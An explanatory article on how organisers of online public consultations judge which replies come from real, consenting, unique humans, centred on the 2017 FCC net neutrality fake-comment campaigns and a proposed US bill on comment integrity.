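# Deciding who counts as a real human in online consultations: bot detection, proof of personhood and fraud screening

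## Online consultations and what "a real human" can mean

In a consultation, a public body, company or research group asks people for their views before it makes a decision. Most large consultations now run online. The organiser publishes a proposal, and for some weeks people can tick boxes or write comments on a web form. Almost anyone with the link can reply, often under any name, so the organiser has to judge which replies come from real people. Organisers now leave part of that judgment to software. The tools range from CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to tell people from programs, to face scans and classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. All of them make mistakes, and some test for something other than what the organiser needs to know, because "a real human" can mean several different things.

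Governments routinely hold consultations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran 417 public consultations between 2015 and 2018, according to the European Court of Auditors' *‘Have your say!’* (2019). Anyone may reply to these, whereas only invited groups can answer a "targeted" consultation. Excluding the largest one each year, the public consultations averaged about 500 participants in 2015 and 2016 and about 2,000 in 2017 and 2018. British government departments run around 500 consultations a year, according to the government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

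In the United States, the equivalent is notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that proposes a rule must usually invite "data, views, or arguments" from interested persons, consider them, and respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. Many agencies collect the comments on Regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that the site's published comments on rules rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Much of the volume comes from a small number of proposals that drew very large, organised responses.

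### Evidence or a count

An organiser can weigh the arguments and information in the replies, or count the replies as a measure of opinion. Officials mostly say they weigh them. Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, interviewed civil servants and outside respondents for the UK's medicines regulator. They found that staff read the replies, log each one in a table with a two- or three-line summary, and pass on those that contain usable evidence. When a campaign gets members of the public to send the same letter, some teams read that letter once and record how many copies came in, but the number has no effect on the policy. One reply with new evidence could outweigh a hundred objections without evidence. Respondents often treated the consultation as a democratic exercise or a petition instead.

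American administrative lawyers have the same disagreement. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, expressly left the question open in its recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Three of its senior fellows attached statements. Richard Pierce argued that rulemaking is based on evidence and that the number of comments for or against a rule "should not, and cannot, be a factor", and Randolph May broadly agreed. Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a plebiscite, but pointed out that many rules depend on values as well as technical facts, and that what ordinary people think is relevant to questions of value. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones in the Great Lakes and eventually abandoned them. She wrote that it would have detected the public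 resistance if it had seriously sought comment. For her, a large number of comments is a yellow flag that should prompt the agency to investigate. That seems right, but the number means little if anyone can inflate it with a script, so her position depends on somebody checking the comments.

In practice, politicians count the replies. In 2018 the Commission asked Europeans whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, and 84% of some 4.6 million valid replies favoured stopping. BloombergQuint's *Europe Should Be on Summertime Forever, EU Commission Says* (2018) quotes the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, as saying "People want this, we're doing this." In the European Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements* (2018), however, his own officials cautioned that consultations, unlike surveys, are not statistically representative, and noted that 70% of the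 replies came from Germany, which had about a sixth of the EU's population.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, as Marcum and Paine note, but journalists report the total shown on a proposal's web page. In 2026 they cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants. The page showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) put the true count at a little over 164,000 and traced such inflated totals to a weakness in the comment form that let a single submitter add to the figure at will. The GSA closed the loophole that September but did not correct the old totals.

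Some fake responses can affect a consultation only if officials count the answers. In 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted on a "smokefree generation" and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. It flagged 90,835 of them, or 76%, as coming from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*, every flagged response had ticked boxes but no free text, and all but two answered only three questions. Over 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The flagged responses contained no written evidence for officials to consider, but counting them would have produced a large majority against the policy. The department left them out, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

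### Five meanings of "real"

When an organiser asks whether a response is real, the question may be any of these:

1. Did a human submit it?
2. Does each human count only once?
3. Did the person named on it consent?
4. Are the view and the words that person's own?
5. Is the person entitled to take part?

A bot is a program that submits responses without a person acting on each one. When planners in Perth, Australia, used social media to promote a survey about the city's future, about 600 of the more than 2,000 responses came from bots. Particle, a science magazine, described the bots' comments as ranging from nonsense to the "eerily coherent". A CAPTCHA addresses only whether a human submitted the response. In a footnote, ACUS distinguishes software that verifies that a commenter is human from software that makes commenters prove who they are.

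A CAPTCHA does not ensure that each person is counted once, because someone with several email addresses can solve it repeatedly. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many participants. As a simple defence in the clock-change consultation, the Commission treated replies from the same email address as duplicates, which cut about 4.7 million replies to 4,552,330.

A falsely attributed comment is one that somebody files under a real person's name without that person's consent. Both the sender and the named person may be real. In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California proposed a rule to encourage heat pumps in place of gas heaters, and received 20,000 comments opposing it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's own executive director then got an email thanking him for his "opposition". The 2017 net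 neutrality consultation, on US internet rules, received millions of falsely attributed comments.

Whether the view and the words belong to the person is the least clear of the five, because someone can hold a view and borrow the words, as people do when they sign a charity's standard letter. ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance software produced, and it recommends that agencies flag such comments where they can. In defending campaign letters, Mendelson observed that companies hire lawyers to write their comments and everyone still attributes the views to the companies. Her argument reaches further than she took it, since it is hard to see why a tenant who gets a chatbot to draft a letter, reads it and agrees with it should count for less. Regulators already meet many such people. *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (Etherington, 2026) describes a marked increase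 in long, sophisticated submissions that complainants and professionals produce with language models.

Who is entitled to reply depends on the rules of the consultation. A city may want replies only from its residents, and a targeted consultation only from those it invited. Even where anybody may reply, the capacity in which they reply can matter. In the clock-change consultation, the Commission checked the names, staff numbers and email addresses of respondents who said they were businesses or public authorities, and moved many of them into the "citizens" category. Mendelson gives the example of a comment on disability access, which ought to carry different weight if the writer uses a wheelchair.

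Suppose a city asks its residents about closing a street to cars. Maria lives on the street and isn't confident in written English, so she gives her notes to a chatbot, checks the result and sends it under her own name. Tom, who lives next door, types one comment in his own name and a second, reworded, in the name of his brother, who knows nothing about it. Maria's comment is genuine in every respect except that a chatbot worded it. Tom wrote his second comment himself, but his brother didn't consent to it, and the city has now counted Tom twice. A CAPTCHA would let all three comments through. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and a perfect one would flag only Maria's.

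### Two ways of being wrong

A false rejection happens when those running a check treat a real, entitled participant as fake. A false acceptance happens when they treat a fake or duplicate participant as real.

Making a check stricter usually means that fewer people are wrongly let in but more are wrongly turned away. Suppose a bar must refuse anyone under 18, and the doorman can judge age only by people's faces. If he turns away people who look under 18, some 17-year-olds who look older will get in. If he turns away everyone who looks under 25, hardly any 17-year-olds will get in, but he will also refuse many 22-year-olds. No cut-off avoids both errors, because some 17-year-olds look older than some 22-year-olds. He can do better only with better evidence, such as identity cards, but then he will turn away adults who left theirs at home or never had one.

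The Commission's email rule worked the same way. It would have dropped one reply from a couple who each replied from a shared address, while one person with three addresses could have had three replies counted. A stricter rule, such as one reply per internet connection, would have stopped more repeat replies but also excluded more people in families, shared flats and offices.

Which error costs more depends on what the replies are for. If the organiser is counting, tens of thousands of false acceptances can reverse the result, and a few scattered false rejections barely move it. If the organiser wants evidence, one rejected reply may be the only one that mentioned the problem. Organisers also seldom know their own error rates. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes 76% of the responses to the smokefree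 consultation as bot-generated, but the researchers were relying on the health department's flags, which Bot Mutiny reports they could not independently verify. How many of the 90,835 came from real people in a hurry, nobody outside the department can say. (The uniformity of the responses suggests very few.)

### Who runs the checks

The agency holding a consultation often doesn't run the check on who is commenting. In the United States, the GSA controls the form for agencies that use Regulations.gov, and commenters there must give an email address and some personal details and pass a CAPTCHA, according to Common Dreams. The GSA also decides who may file on behalf of others. For years, advocacy groups could collect comments on their own websites and send them to Regulations.gov through a software connection, until the GSA switched it off in 2025 (Harvard EELP, *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group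 Comment Tool*, 2025). Software submitted these comments in bulk, but each one could still come from a real person. Other agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, have built their own systems.

In other consultations, a private company supplies the form. Commonplace, a British vendor, advertises defences against fake engagement. *AI in public consultations*, from another vendor, Delib, notes that UK councils typically require an auditable record of how the organiser handled each submission. Outside contractors sometimes sort the replies afterwards, as one helped to do for the clock-change consultation. Other companies provide security tools, such as Google's reCAPTCHA, or check identity documents. Researchers and companies often use a survey panel instead of an open form. The panel is a firm that keeps a pool of people who answer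 questionnaires for small payments. It does its own screening before the client sees any answers, and the payments give people a reason to join several times.

Checks that produce a score often use machine learning. Security software looks at a visitor's browser, network address and behaviour on the page to estimate the risk that the visitor is a program. One version of reCAPTCHA gives the website a score between 0 and 1, and the site's owner chooses the cut-off. Face-matching software measures how similar a selfie is to a passport photograph. Text classifiers group near-identical comments or estimate whether a model wrote them, and some US agencies are considering systems to screen out possibly AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In each case somebody has to choose a cut-off, and an agency that keeps the vendor's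 default setting lets the vendor decide how many real people to turn away.

The British government's tool, Consult, also uses AI models to sort the replies that get through. It sorts thousands in hours, whereas manual analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000. A fake that passes the entry check may therefore reach the policy team only as part of an AI summary, where nobody will notice that it reads oddly.

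Fake comments are harder to detect from their text in late 2026 than they were in 2017. Most of the fake net neutrality comments came from crude search-and-replace on a few base texts, which is a large part of why analysts could find them. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reported a warning that machine learning could soon generate endless variations instead. Ordinary chatbots can now write fluent comments for anyone who asks, each with its own argument and anecdote. AI agents, which are models that can operate a web browser by themselves, can also read the consultation questions, fill in the form and submit it with nobody watching.

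Honest people use the same tools. A man with failing eyesight may tell his agent why he opposes the bus cuts and ask it to send his response to the council. The view is his and he chose to send it, so the response did not come from a bot in the sense defined above. But every signal that reaches the council's server, from the typing speed to the prose, will look like a program's.

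## The fake comments on net neutrality, 2017

In April 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to abolish its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency had adopted the rules two years earlier by classifying providers as common carriers under Title II of the Communications Act. Its new chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to reverse the classification and return to lighter regulation. The public could comment online from 27 April to 30 August, and the FCC received about 22 million comments, more than five times as many as in 2014, when it had last consulted on the subject.

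In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. By then journalists, academics, pollsters and the broadband industry had analyzed the same public file to work out which comments came from real people. They reached very different answers, mostly because they disagreed about what should count as fake.

### How the FCC took comments

Comments went into the Electronic Comment Filing System, an online database. Anyone could fill in its web form with a name, a postal address, an email address and some text. Groups that had collected many comments could submit them in bulk. Because the FCC expected a very large number of comments, it also let these groups upload whole files through the storage service Box.com, according to BuzzFeed News, in *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. Nobody had to prove who they were. In a letter from the FCC (2018), Pai told a congressman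 that the agency had "never burdened commenters with providing identity verification", because it gave no extra weight to a comment based on who had sent it and because checking everyone would have taken massive resources.

The FCC's comment form had one check, which was meant to confirm that each email address belonged to a real account. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a study by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, covered all 21.7 million comments and found that only 3% had definitely gone through this check. One comment in ten had no email address, and 9,190 gave an address without an @ sign. The address example@example.com appeared 7,513 times. Nearly 17,000 commenters gave their name as "Net Neutrality". The FCC accepted and published all of these comments.

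In the same four months in which it accepted millions of fake comments without question, the FCC also mistook a crowd of real people for a cyberattack. On Sunday 7 May, the comedian John Oliver spent nearly 20 minutes of his television show on the proposal and urged viewers to comment, and the FCC's site could not handle the traffic. The agency announced that it had suffered a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests from many machines to knock it offline. There had been no attack. The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found no signs of coordination, such as identical requests, and the FBI had no intelligence of any. According to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, the inspector general blamed the design of the site and a "flash crowd" of people following the links from Oliver's programme.

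### Who sent the fakes

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, published the results of her office's investigation in May 2021. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) gives the breakdown. Some 8.5 million fake comments supported repeal and came from a campaign that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had funded with $4.2 million. Another 9.3 million opposed repeal. A 19-year-old college student had submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software, and investigators could not find the source of the other 1.6 million. (Some news stories credit the student with all 9.3 million.)

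The student made up the names and addresses on his comments, while the industry campaign on the other side mostly used those of real people who had never agreed to comment, some of whom were dead. One of the campaign's comments, urging the FCC to drop the rules, used the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

The FCC had no duty to count the comments, but the industry paid for them because the organisers expected the total to matter politically. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes internal emails that investigators obtained. The organisers thought public support would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". One executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted the comments submitted so that Pai could "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

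Broadband for America bought the comments from lead-generation firms, which collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. The method was legitimate as planned. A website would offer a reward, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male-enhancement product, in exchange for personal details. Next to the offer, the site would invite the visitor to join the campaign against net neutrality, and the firm would file a comment for each person who accepted. This method, which marketers call co-registration, was supposed to produce nearly 80% of the campaign's comments, and online adverts the rest.

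In practice the firms either did not invite people to comment or ignored their answers. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments From Stolen Identities* quotes the investigators' finding that Fluent, the largest firm, which supplied about 4.8 million comments, "never asked a single person for their consent". A small Californian advertising company claimed that its adverts had won over more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers had stolen and dumped online in 2016. It took nearly all the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. The attorney general did not name the company, but BuzzFeed News had identified it in 2019 as LCX Digital.

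BuzzFeed News found LCX through the Box.com uploads, which often showed who had delivered a file. Reporters took large samples of the email addresses from 1.9 million comments that Media Bridge, a political consultancy, had uploaded and ran them through Have I Been Pwned, a website that shows whether an address has appeared in known data breaches. They found 94% of the addresses in a single breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions. No other large uploader's list overlapped with that breach by more than half. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans appear in some breached database.

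A commenter named Luke Skywalker, with an address in Marietta, Georgia, opposed net neutrality, and his name, email and street address exactly matched the breached record. Of some 100,000 people who had commented on cable set-top boxes in 2016, 99.9% appeared again a year later, at the same addresses, as commenters on net neutrality. The point about breaches in general is fair, but it explains neither finding. No campaign could find all its old signatories, let alone persuade 99.9% of them to sign again.

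The investigators wrote that the organisers had ignored warning signs. But they found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly about the fraud, so they did not find that those companies had broken New York law. The money had passed through several intermediaries. In LCX's case, Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX.

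The six supplier firms did pay, but their total of about $5 million was not much more than the campaign had cost. In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000, and all three accepted rules for any future campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023) reported a second round of settlements, in which LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a total of $615,000. LCX's share was $400,000, according to Good Jobs First's corporate-misconduct database. SHOOTonline reported that James's office found LCX and Lead ID had each invented responses for 1.5 million people, and Ifficient had supplied more than 840,000 fake responses. The three firms in the first round had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped to generate over a million comments for rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency and other federal bodies.

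### Sorting the same file six ways

Long before the attorney general finished, other people had tried to sort the comments. They had no subpoenas and worked only from the name, address, email, time and text that the FCC had published for each comment.

In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao analysed the text of the comments using clustering, which groups documents by how similar they are. Fortune (2017) reported that he found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates. He did not call all of these fake, because many came from ordinary mailing campaigns in which real people sign a standard letter. He focused on one group of 1.3 million comments, all in favour of repeal, that shared the same sentence structure but had different words in the same slots. Hitlin and colleagues quote two comments from a batch of this kind. One refers to "Obama's policy to take over the web", the other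 to "The previous administration's policy to control the Internet", and each goes on to call the policy a betrayal, first of net neutrality and then of the open internet. Either comment could be one person's opinion, but side by side they are plainly the output of a program that picks a phrase for each slot.

A search for exact copies would not have flagged these comments. Kao concluded from their wording alone that software had written them, and BuzzFeed News later confirmed this when it found the same statements in files that Media Bridge had uploaded with names from LCX. Kao also suspected many more fakes among the comments for repeal, and the attorney general's count of 8.5 million confirmed that too.

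After Kao set aside the duplicates and templates, about 800,000 comments remained, and more than 99% of them wanted to keep the rules. At Stanford, Singel (2018) sorted the same comments by state and congressional district in *Filtering Out the Bots* and read 1,000 of them by hand. Education Week (2018) reports that all but three of those 1,000 opposed repeal.

Singel's hand count confirms that Kao's software classified the comments correctly, but both men worked from the same set, so it is not an independent estimate of opinion. The set also leaves out everyone who signed a form letter, although Singel wrote that not all such comments are fake. People who write their own letter to a regulator tend to feel strongly, so they don't represent the public as a whole, but nearly all of those who wrote about this question seem to have been on one side.

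Hitlin and colleagues compared the texts of the comments using cosine similarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two documents are, and treated any pair scoring 0.95 or above as the same comment. By that measure, 6% of the comments were unique. 57% of the comments carried either an email address that appeared on another comment or one from a known provider of disposable addresses. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within a single second. The biggest burst, 475,482 comments at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, consisted almost entirely of variations on a letter from battleforthenet.com, a campaign site that supported the rules.

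Nearly half a million comments arriving in one second could come from a bot, or from a campaign that spent weeks collecting signatures and then delivered them in one file, as the FCC had invited campaigns to do. The Pew researchers said that bulk filing was not in itself wrong and that the text of a letter did not reveal who had sent the copies. But VentureBeat claimed in its headline that 57% of the comments "appear fake". *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017), a statement by Fight for the Future, which had campaigned to keep the rules, accused Pew of conflating legitimate advocacy with fraud. In *Our Response to Concerns Raised About Our Analysis*, Pew's Lee Rainie conceded two factual errors but stood by the findings. Pew's numbers were sound, but they described how comments had reached the FCC, and many readers took them as a measure of fraud.

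The industry group Broadband for America commissioned an analysis from Emprata, a data analytics firm, which published its results at the end of August 2017 in *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*. Emprata found that 60% of all comments opposed repeal and 39% supported it. It then removed about 7.75 million near-identical comments whose email addresses came from the website FakeMailGenerator.com. Nearly all of these opposed repeal, and without them 61% of comments supported repeal and 38% opposed it. The removed comments are almost certainly the college student's, since the number, the side and the invented identities all fit. The Benton Institute's *Survey: Most Verifiable FCC Comments Favor Title II Repeal* reports Broadband for America's claim that 69.9% of comments supported repeal once the fake and "unverifiable international" ones were excluded.

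Each filtering step was defensible on its own. The FakeMailGenerator comments were fake, and an American regulator might well discount foreign addresses. Judging by the difference between Emprata's totals and the coalition's, the filtering removed about 9.5 million comments against repeal and 578 in favour. If the attorney general's later count is right, it missed about 8.5 million fakes that the coalition itself had paid for, out of the 8.6 million comments for repeal that remained. Emprata had warned that it could not authenticate anyone, and that any conclusion would depend on which comments the reader took to be real.

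The table sets out what different choices do to the result. The fourth row is a calculation from Emprata's counts.

| Comments included | Against repeal | For repeal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60% | 39% | Emprata |
| All except FakeMailGenerator addresses | 38% | 61% | Emprata |
| All except "fake" and foreign ones | 29.5% | 69.9% | Broadband for America, via Benton Institute |
| Each different text once | 98.6% | 1.4% | Emprata |
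| 1,000 original comments, read by hand | 99.7% | 0.3% | Singel |

Subtracting the fake comments the attorney general identified from Emprata's totals leaves about 3.8 million comments against repeal and no more than a few hundred thousand in favour. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different dates and methods, but it puts the genuine comments much closer to the bottom of the table than to the middle.

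Two analyses disagreed about which comment was the most common. Hitlin and colleagues at Pew identified the letter from battleforthenet.com, with 2.8 million copies. Emprata identified a single sentence in favour of "strong net neutrality", with almost 7.6 million copies, which does not appear among Pew's top seven. The signatures probably explain the difference. Each copy ended with a name, and in a text that short, a different name can change enough characters to pull the similarity score below 0.95. That cut-off worked well on long letters but would then have split up the largest batch of fakes in the file.

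Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017) describes two surveys that asked people whether they had submitted the comments filed under their names. The Wall Street Journal reached 2,757 people, and 72% said they had not. Startup Policy Lab drew a random sample of 450,000 commenters, quoted each person's supposed comment back to them and asked whether they had submitted it. Among those who replied, 88% of the people named on comments for repeal said no, compared with 4% of those named on comments for net neutrality.

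The survey's 88% figure was a good early indication of what investigators would find in the industry's campaign, but its 4% figure was badly misleading about the other side, where 9.3 million comments turned out to be fake. The survey could not reach the commenters the student had invented. Emailing named authors to ask whether they commented exposes stolen names but not invented ones, and people who ignore such emails may differ from those who answer.

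### What the FCC and the courts did

The FCC kept every comment. Pai had said he would err on the side of inclusiveness, even if that meant accepting some mass-produced comments. In May 2017 more than a dozen people who had found comments opposing the net neutrality rules under their names asked the agency to remove them, according to Next TV's *Title II Fans Claim Identity Theft*. Pai told the congressman in his letter that such people could file a further statement in the public record saying that the comment wasn't theirs. New York's attorney general said that November that the agency had given the state's investigators "no substantive response". The FCC later refused to give BuzzFeed News the server logs that might have shown where suspicious comments came from.

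On 14 December 2017 the FCC voted three to two for repeal. In its final order, released on 4 January, it refused to delay over comments under "allegedly 'fake' names" (quoted in Decker, *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*) because it had not relied on them. Pai made the argument at more length in his letter, writing that the Commission did not tally comments and that if it did, it would need calculators instead of commissioners. The order had nearly 200 pages and well over a thousand footnotes, and it cited none of the bare statements for or against Title II.

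That is a coherent position if a consultation exists only to collect evidence, since a one-line fake contains none. Pai did not keep to it. In December 2018, eight months after the letter, he answered a dissent by Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner who had accused the FCC of hiding what it knew about the fraud. Fortune (2018) quotes his reply, in which he pointed out that half a million comments from Russian email addresses and nearly eight million from FakeMailGenerator domains had supported her side. He was using the numbers to discredit his opponents, having said that numbers did not matter. (An address that someone types into a form is also weak evidence about Russia. Emprata counted 444,925 comments with Russian addresses and did not verify any of them.)

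He also leaves out the people whose names the firms used. Sarah Reeves of Oregon found a comment on the FCC's website under the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was posted. The comment harmed Reeves whether or not any official read it.

In October 2019, two years after the fake comments became public knowledge, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal. Techdirt's *The FCC To Field More Comments On Net Neutrality* (2020) explains that the court struck down a provision barring states from passing their own protections and sent several other parts back to the FCC to reconsider. The FCC then invited more public comments on those parts.

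### Which checks would have worked

A CAPTCHA on the web form would not have stopped the files that campaigns uploaded in bulk, or the human employees of lead-generation firms. Checking whether each named person existed would have done harm, because it would have favored the comments for repeal. Nearly all of these were fake, but the firms had filled them in with the details of real people from marketing lists and stolen databases. Emprata checked a sample of the postal addresses and found that 84% of those on comments for repeal were valid, against 68% of those on comments opposing it. Contact details were complete on 98% of the comments for repeal and 70% of the others. The student's invented addresses account for part of the gap.

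Ralph Reed, a political strategist who worked on the campaign for Broadband for America, denied through his lawyer that he or his company had knowingly used anyone's name without permission. The lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the vendors had assured Reed's company they verified every name and address against public databases. The vendors could have done so and still filed 1.4 million stolen names, because nearly all of them would have passed the check.

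A search for duplicates can also flag genuine comments. Many people had meant to send the battleforthenet.com letter, but their comments were identical, came from a handful of sources and arrived in the same second. The template comments with LCX's names varied in wording and carried plausible addresses. A reviewer who went by surface appearance would have rejected the battleforthenet.com letters and kept the LCX comments.

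The FCC could have checked whether people had consented to the comments filed in their names simply by sending a confirmation message for every comment, including bulk uploads. Most of the messages about stolen names would have reached the people concerned, who could have objected in May 2017 instead of finding out from a reporter. The student's comments, which used disposable email addresses, would have needed a different check, but Emprata identified them with a list of ten email domains.

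The attorney general recommended that agencies guard against unauthorised bulk submissions and that advocacy groups confirm each person's consent before filing in their name. A vendor's promise would not be enough, since investigators found that LCX had fabricated all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three other campaigns.

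## Deciding what to check

In the net neutrality consultation, the main problem with the industry's comments was that the people named on them had not agreed to them. Looking up names or searching for duplicates would not have tested for that. An organiser therefore has to decide which meaning of "real" the consultation depends on before choosing any software. Otherwise whoever built the web form makes the choice, probably by including a CAPTCHA, which checks only whether a human is submitting the comment.

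### What the replies are for

The right check depends mostly on what the organiser will do with the replies. An organiser looking for evidence it can test needs to know very little about who sent it. If someone tells a medicines regulator that a tablet's coating dissolves too early, the regulator can test the tablet, even if the author used a false name, sent the reply three times or had a chatbot write it. The author matters more when the regulator can't test the claim, as with "I took this drug for six years and it damaged my hearing", because then the author's experience is the evidence.

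An organiser who plans to report a percentage needs to know that each person replied only once and, if the percentage is meant to describe a town or a profession, that each person belongs to it. An organiser who publishes names beside the comments also has a responsibility to the people named, however officials use the comments.

Suppose a council asks whether to close a street to cars and gets 3,000 replies, 1,650 against and 1,350 in favour. If one script sent 1,000 of the opposing replies, the people who replied favour the closure by 1,350 to 650, or about two to one. If those 1,000 replies instead came from residents who had a chatbot word their objections, then read the result and agreed with it, 55% of respondents are against. An AI-text detector might flag the same 1,000 replies in both cases.

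The table lists common threats with the checks that address them. One check, proof of personhood, is any method of showing that an account belongs to one human who has no other account in the same system.

| Threat | What is false | A check that addresses it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script submits responses | No person sent them | A CAPTCHA or similar test on the form | Looking up the names, if the script uses real ones |
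| A paid campaign gathers responses | Often nothing, though the funder may be hidden | Making the campaign name its funder, and asking a sample of signatories whether they agreed | A CAPTCHA |
| Someone uses other people's names | The consent | A message asking each named person to confirm | Looking up the names |
| One person responds many times | The number of people | Proof of personhood, or one reply per email address as a weak substitute | A CAPTCHA |
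| A willing person sends AI-written text | Nothing, or the source of the reasoning | A question on the form about who or what helped | A CAPTCHA, a confirmation message or proof of personhood |
| An outsider replies | The claim to belong | An invitation code or proof of address | Any test for humans |

A CAPTCHA is cheap and sometimes useful, but it addresses only the first row. An organiser worried about a count needs to look at the fourth row, and one who publishes names needs the third.

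Paid campaigns are hard to judge because an honest one contains nothing fake. Unions, charities and companies pay staff to find supporters and help them write in. The broadband industry's 2017 campaign was meant to work this way, but the FCC could have found out that it didn't by messaging a few thousand of the people named in the comments.

Threats also combine, but each check makes it harder for honest people to take part, so running all of them rarely makes sense. A parish council that requires proof of address, a face scan and a confirmed email before anyone can comment on a bus shelter will keep out most fakes, but it will also put off most people who wanted to comment.

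### What American law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act entitles "interested persons" to comment, and in American administrative law a "person" can be a company or an association as well as a human. The Act does not require commenters to identify themselves, or agencies to check who they are or count them. People may comment anonymously. An agency's form can ask for more than the Act does, as the one on Regulations.gov does when it asks for an email address, but the agency does not necessarily verify the details.

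Anonymity can help an agency get useful comments. A worker at a chemical plant may know that her employer already breaks the limit that an agency proposes to relax. The agency needs to hear from her, but she may not write if her name will appear on a public website. However, an agency that accepts anonymous comments can't tell whether she has written once or five times. That matters a lot if the agency or anyone else treats the total as a vote, but not much if the agency weighs arguments, because the fifth copy adds nothing to the first.

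So US law suits a consultation that collects evidence better than one that counts heads.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill now in Congress, the Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643), would add a check for humans. Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced it in July 2026. A week later, the House Oversight Committee approved a substitute version by its chairman, James Comer (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643*, 2026).

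Under this version, the head of an agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted each electronic comment when it arrives. Agencies must also identify and label mass comments, which the bill defines as a large, organised volume of identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. Each agency has a year to adopt a policy on how it will post and consider mass comments and computer-generated ones. A comment is computer-generated if software "primarily" generated its substance.

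The human check therefore concerns who sent the comment, while the definition of "computer-generated" concerns who came up with its content. If a man asks a chatbot for 300 words against a rule he hasn't read and files them himself, he passes the human check because he submitted the comment. The comment is still computer-generated, and how the agency handles it depends on its policy. If a bot files 10,000 copies of a paragraph that a lobbyist wrote unaided, the copies fail the human check but are not computer-generated. They count as a mass comment only if they come from different signatories.

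The bill requires agencies to verify "whether" a human sent a comment, but it neither requires them to reject comments that fail the check nor forbids them from doing so.

Maria gave her own notes to a chatbot and checked the result, so her comment shouldn't count as computer-generated under the definition. An AI-text detector can't tell that the substance was hers, because it estimates where the wording came from. An agency that used one to apply its policy would flag Maria along with the man who hadn't read the rule. Tom's second comment, which he wrote himself and sent in his brother's name, would pass every test in the bill.

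The bill doesn't address consent, which is a large gap because stolen names caused most of the harm in 2017. It also doesn't define what it means for a human being to "submit" a comment that arrives in a bulk file. If the person who uploads the file counts, the 1.4 million comments that LCX attached to stolen names would pass. But if each signatory has to send their own, 50,000 genuine signatures that a charity collects and delivers together would fail, although the bill's purpose clause calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process".

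Higgins's own example shows a similar gap. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), he recalled that staff had noticed identical comments from false profiles some years ago, before AI, and described one man using many email addresses to send the same comment. If that man fills in the form by hand each time, a human has submitted every copy, so catching him would require a check on uniqueness, which the bill does not include.

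The wording for the human check, "to the greatest extent possible", is also stricter than the wording for mass comments, which requires only a reasonable determination "to the extent practicable". Taken literally, the stricter wording could justify anything from a CAPTCHA to a face scan. The text sets no limits on cost or loss of privacy, provides no appeal for commenters who fail, and does not mention people who can't complete such tests. Guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), due within 240 days of enactment, would have to settle how far agencies go.

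The order of the deadlines is also odd. Agencies would have one year to decide how to treat computer-generated comments, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have two years to recommend how to recognise them.

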